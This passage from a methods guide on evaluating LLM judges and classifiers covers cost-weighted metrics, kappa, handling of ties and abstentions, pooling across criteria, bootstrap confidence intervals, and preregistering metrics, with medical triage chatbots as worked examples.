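4. What does each kind of error cost?

Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, offer a much longer procedure of this kind for medical images. Users describe their task in a "problem fingerprint", and a decision tree leads from there to suitable metrics. For ordered answers and ranges, a short table covers most cases:

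| Answer | Reference and use | Metric | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category | Outcome, and someone acts on the category | Expected cost | Errors in opposite directions rarely cost the same |
| One category | Opinion, and the question is whether the model grades as people do | Weighted kappa, with both means | Neither side is the truth, and kappa gives both the same role |
| One category or score | Either, and someone picks the best of several candidates | Share of the possible gain | Only the order within each set of candidates matters |
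| Probabilities over categories | An outcome or a single rating | RPS, with weighted cut points if some matter more | It rewards honest probabilities and uses the order |
| Probabilities over categories | Many ratings per item | KL divergence | It compares the model with the raters' whole distribution |
| Range with a stated level | Outcome | Interval score, with coverage | Coverage alone is easy to game |
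| Range of probability | Yes/no event | Brier score, after asking for a single probability | No score makes an honest range the uniquely best report |

An opinion can also serve as the standard for action, as when a hospital treats its physicians' verdict as correct. Expected cost is then suitable, although it measures the cost of departing from the physicians' verdict, not from the truth. Testing whether a model could replace a human rater requires the same test for both. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* therefore also treats the LLM judge as one more rater and measures its agreement with each human.

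A judge's scores can have an acceptable overall correlation with reference scores and still be a poor guide for choosing among responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But using GPT-5's scores to choose one of the four responses captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, which doesn't help with choosing among responses to the same prompt.

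### Expected cost

To calculate expected cost, an evaluator first writes down a cost matrix, which gives the cost $c_{ij}$ of answering $j$ when the truth is $i$. If $N_{ij}$ items fall in that cell of the agreement table, then:

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,N_{ij}$$

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) recommends setting the cost of each kind of error with experts in the task, then dividing the model's expected cost by that of the best constant answer. A normalized cost above 1 means the user would do better to ignore the model and always give that constant answer.

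Suppose that a clinic considers it ten times as bad to call a high-risk patient low-risk as the reverse:

| True risk | Called low | Called medium | Called high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| High | 20 | 8 | 0 |

The clinic tests two models on 100 patients, of whom 20 are at low risk, 60 at medium and 20 at high. Model C calls five high-risk patients low, Model D calls five low-risk patients high, and both get everyone else right:

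| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Linear kappa | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| QWK | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Expected cost | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Normalized expected cost | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Linear and quadratic weights depend only on the distance between two categories, so they can't distinguish these models, but expected cost differs tenfold. Model C is no better than calling all 100 patients high-risk, which would also have an expected cost of 1.00 per patient.

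One could use the clinic's costs as the weights in weighted kappa, since the weights don't have to be symmetric. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024) uses such a kappa for yes/no diagnostic tests, with separate losses for missed cases and false alarms. But kappa would still compare Model C with random assignment of its own answers, which costs 2.68 per patient. Model C's kappa would be 0.63, which doesn't show that giving every patient the same answer does equally well. This weak baseline is one reason Maier-Hein and colleagues generally prefer expected cost to weighted kappa when the costs are known. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) likewise uses average cost as its main metric, with QWK as a supplement.

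A recent test of a health chatbot shows how much a symmetric metric can hide. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, compared its advice in 770 simulated cases with the majority or most common view of up to five physicians:

| Physicians' label | Chatbot: immediate care | Chatbot: nonurgent care | Chatbot: self-care |
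|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent (406) | 378 | 27 | 1 |
| Nonurgent (305) | 17 | 232 | 56 |
| Self-care (59) | 0 | 23 | 36 |

QWK for this table is 0.81, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. It would still be 0.81 if the rows and columns were swapped, which would turn 84 recommendations that were not urgent enough into 84 that were too urgent. Patwardhan and colleagues instead set separate limits for errors in each direction before the analysis. The chatbot recommended too low a level of care in 6.9% of urgent cases (limit 5%) and 18.4% of nonurgent ones (limit 15%), so it failed both tests. It passed the third test because its advice was too urgent in only 11.0% of the cases where that was possible (limit 30%).

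A single overall rate can also hide where the errors fall. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. On the 50 high-risk questions, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, these errors matter more because they can delay life-saving treatment, whereas advice that is too urgent mainly leads to unnecessary use of health services.

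As with preset buckets, the most probable category isn't always the best answer. If a model assigns a patient a 70% chance of being low-risk, 20% medium and 10% high, the expected penalty under the clinic's matrix is 2.6 for "low", 1.5 for "medium" and 1.6 for "high", so "medium" is the best answer. The evaluator should therefore give the model the penalties, or ask for probabilities and calculate which answer has the lowest expected penalty.

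### Collapsing the scale to one cut point

If only one boundary on the scale affects decisions, the evaluator can merge the categories on each side of it. Suppose a service uses the chatbot only to decide who needs care immediately. The only errors in the table are then 28 missed urgent cases and 17 false alarms. Sending everyone to immediate care would cause no misses and 364 false alarms. The chatbot is better if a miss is less than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, since 28 × 12 + 17 = 353, which is just under 364.

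This figure depends heavily on the mix of cases, and more than half the test cases were urgent. Ferrer points out that an evaluator can keep the test's error rates and substitute the mix expected in use. If 5% of real cases were urgent, 35% nonurgent and 60% suited to self-care, the chatbot would be better than sending everyone in unless a miss was about 270 times as bad as a false alarm. This assumes the error rates within each group stay the same, which is doubtful if real urgent cases are harder to recognize than simulated ones.

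People often can't name a cost ratio but can say at what risk they would act. Someone who would treat a patient at a 10% risk or above accepts nine false alarms for each case found. The net benefit at that threshold $p$ is:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{cases found}}{N} - \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{false alarms}}{N}$$

Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest plotting net benefit over a reasonable range of thresholds when users disagree about which threshold to use. The plot shows whether the same model is best across the whole range.

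Collapsing the scale to two categories makes many familiar metrics redundant. Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are then all equal, so reporting all five adds no evidence beyond reporting one. Swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms changes neither these coefficients nor kappa, so the report also needs to give both counts.

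Collapsing categories is a mistake when several boundaries matter. Of the 711 patients who needed a clinician, the chatbot also told 57 to care for themselves, and 56 of those errors don't show up in the table for immediate care.

### Ties, invalid answers and abstentions

Some decisions made before applying a metric change the result. Of the 24 papers in Rao and Callison-Burch's survey, 11 dealt mainly with graded scoring and 7 with choices between two answers. Some papers excluded ties, refusals and invalid outputs, and others counted them as a valid label.

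Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which a human and a judge decide whether 100 submissions meet a criterion, and either may answer "cannot assess":

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Human: not met | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Human: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

There are three common ways to handle the abstentions:

| Treatment | Items | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
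|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Recode them as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep them as a third category | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Excluding abstentions shows how often the judge and the human agree when both give an answer. Recoding shows how well the judge identifies the submissions the human would pass. Keeping the third category also tests whether the judge abstains on the same submissions as the human.

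Excluding abstentions lets a judge improve its score by answering only easy items, so the evaluator should also report what share of items the judge answered. If someone has to review every item the judge skips, expected cost can include that review, because the possible decisions don't have to match the categories. For example, an evaluator can add a "refer to a human" column to the clinic's cost matrix. If a referral has a cost of 1, the model should refer the patient in the earlier example, because the lowest expected cost among its other answers is 1.5.

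Invalid answers also need a scoring rule. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) marks an answer incorrect if its software can't read it. Xiao and colleagues planned to give full refusals an accuracy score of 0 but exclude technical failures from analyses that required a response. Counting failures as errors makes sense if users would experience them as errors.

Ties can have a larger effect. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in about two thirds of the pairs. It picked the better response in 67.6% of the pairs without a tie. That figure falls to 55.2% if ties are included and each counts as half right, the expected result of choosing between the two responses at random. Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly nearly eliminated ties and, on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, raised the share of the possible gain it captured from 21% to 61%.

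The reference labels can also contain ties. When physicians were evenly split, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the more urgent category. Choosing the less urgent category instead lowers the rate of missed urgent cases from 6.9% to 5.6%. The rate was 1.0% on cases where all the physicians agreed, so an evaluator who kept only those cases would have made the chatbot look much safer.

### Pooling and averaging over criteria

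Many judges assess several criteria per item. An evaluator can pool all the decisions into one table, calculate the metric for each criterion and average the results, or combine the criteria into one verdict per item before comparing. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with two criteria. Criterion A holds for 80% of items and the judge has a kappa of 0.9 on it, while criterion B holds for 5% and the kappa is 0.2. The average is 0.55, but they put the pooled kappa near 0.85. (If the judge says "yes" as often as the human on each criterion, it is 0.89.)

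Pooled kappa is so high partly because it gives credit for knowing that A is common and B is rare. A judge that never read the items and always answered "yes" to A and "no" to B would have a kappa of 0 on each criterion but a pooled kappa of 0.75. Landesberg's overall correlation was misleading for much the same reason, except that it pooled across prompts rather than criteria.

The average is therefore the safer summary if each criterion matters in its own right. If only the final verdict on an item matters, the evaluator should compare final verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting all three figures when there are more than a handful of criteria.

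### Uncertainty and differences between models

A bootstrap shows how much a metric might change with a different sample of items. The evaluator draws as many items as the original set contained, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then recalculates the metric on several thousand of these samples and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

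Each draw should take a whole item with all its ratings. If a judge grades 100 essays on 10 criteria, misreading one essay can spoil ten grades, so the 1,000 grades are not independent. For an average such as exact agreement, this increases the variance by a factor of roughly $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of grades per essay and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same essay. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.2$ the factor is 2.8, so 1,000 grades give about as much information as 360 independent ones, and the correct interval is 1.7 times as wide as one that assumes independence. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) notes that drawing whole items changes only this interval, not the metric itself.

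The effect on real data varies. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals in 200 groups of six pairs. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11 to 27% but didn't change the ranking of the models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. After allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject, it found in nearly every resample that five or six of the nine gaps were too small to resolve.

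To compare two models on the same items, the evaluator should calculate the metric for both models on each resample and record the difference. An item that is hard for both models then affects both figures, and much of the random variation cancels. Checking whether the two models' intervals overlap is a poor substitute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha on 15 items from a Thai law exam was 0.36 among human examiners (interval −0.09 to 0.71) and 0.77 among three LLMs (0.54 to 0.91). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.76, excludes zero, although it is rough with only 15 items.

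McNemar's test compares two models' exact agreement using only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose one model matches the reference on 150 of 200 essays and another on 138. If the first alone is right on 13 essays and the second alone on 1, the difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). If those counts are 46 and 34, chance could easily explain the same difference of 12 (p is about 0.2). The totals don't show which case applies, so readers also need the counts of essays that only one model got right.

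Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compensates by widening its intervals for differences in kappa, from 95% for one comparison to 97.5% for two and 98.3% for three. A model's answers can also vary from run to run, and bootstrapping a single run does not capture this variation. When Xiao and colleagues asked the same questions again in new conversations, the advice was clinically consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and 85% with Grok 4.1.

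### Fixing the metric in advance

Evaluators who report several metrics can emphasize whichever one makes their model look best. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) say that the metric must match the type of data and the intended decision, and they apply six kinds of measure to the same grades. Six measures can give a fuller picture, but they also give a less careful evaluator six chances to find a good result. The options for handling ties, abstentions and pooling multiply those chances.

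The usual remedy is to choose the main metric or metrics, with all their settings, before seeing any results. Patwardhan and colleagues chose three error rates in advance and set a limit for each, so they had to report that their own company's product missed two of them. If they had been free to choose afterwards, they could have led with a QWK of 0.81. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends publicly registering the analysis plan, including which comparisons the researchers will correct for multiple testing.

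Registration offers less protection with language models than in a clinical trial. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that registration works only if the data don't exist yet, whereas anyone can run a released model, look at the results and then "register" the analysis that worked. Researchers can instead commit to an analysis for a model that has not been released. Evaluators of judges and forecasters can also register the plan before the human ratings exist or the events have happened. Running the model early then reveals much less, because no one can calculate agreement or a score without reference labels.

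If a metric chosen in advance turns out to be the wrong one, evaluators should still report it, explain the problem, and label any replacement as chosen afterwards.

### What to report beside a single number

Most of these items come from Rao and Callison-Burch's eleven-point checklist, extended here to cover costs, ranges and forecasts:

- The answer scale, the source of the reference labels, and the rule for resolving ties between raters.
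- The exact version of the metric, including kappa weights, the cost matrix or the stated level of a range.
- The full agreement table, or the individual forecasts and outcomes, so that readers can calculate other metrics.
- How often the model abstained, tied or gave an invalid answer, and how the evaluator counted these cases.
- Errors in each direction, or the average gap between the model and the reference.
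- Results for each criterion, and whether the main figure pools or averages them.
- The score of the best constant answer and, if the reference is an opinion, of a human rater tested in the same way.
- The number of items and a confidence interval, with the unit that the evaluator resampled.
- Which metric the evaluator chose in advance, and when.
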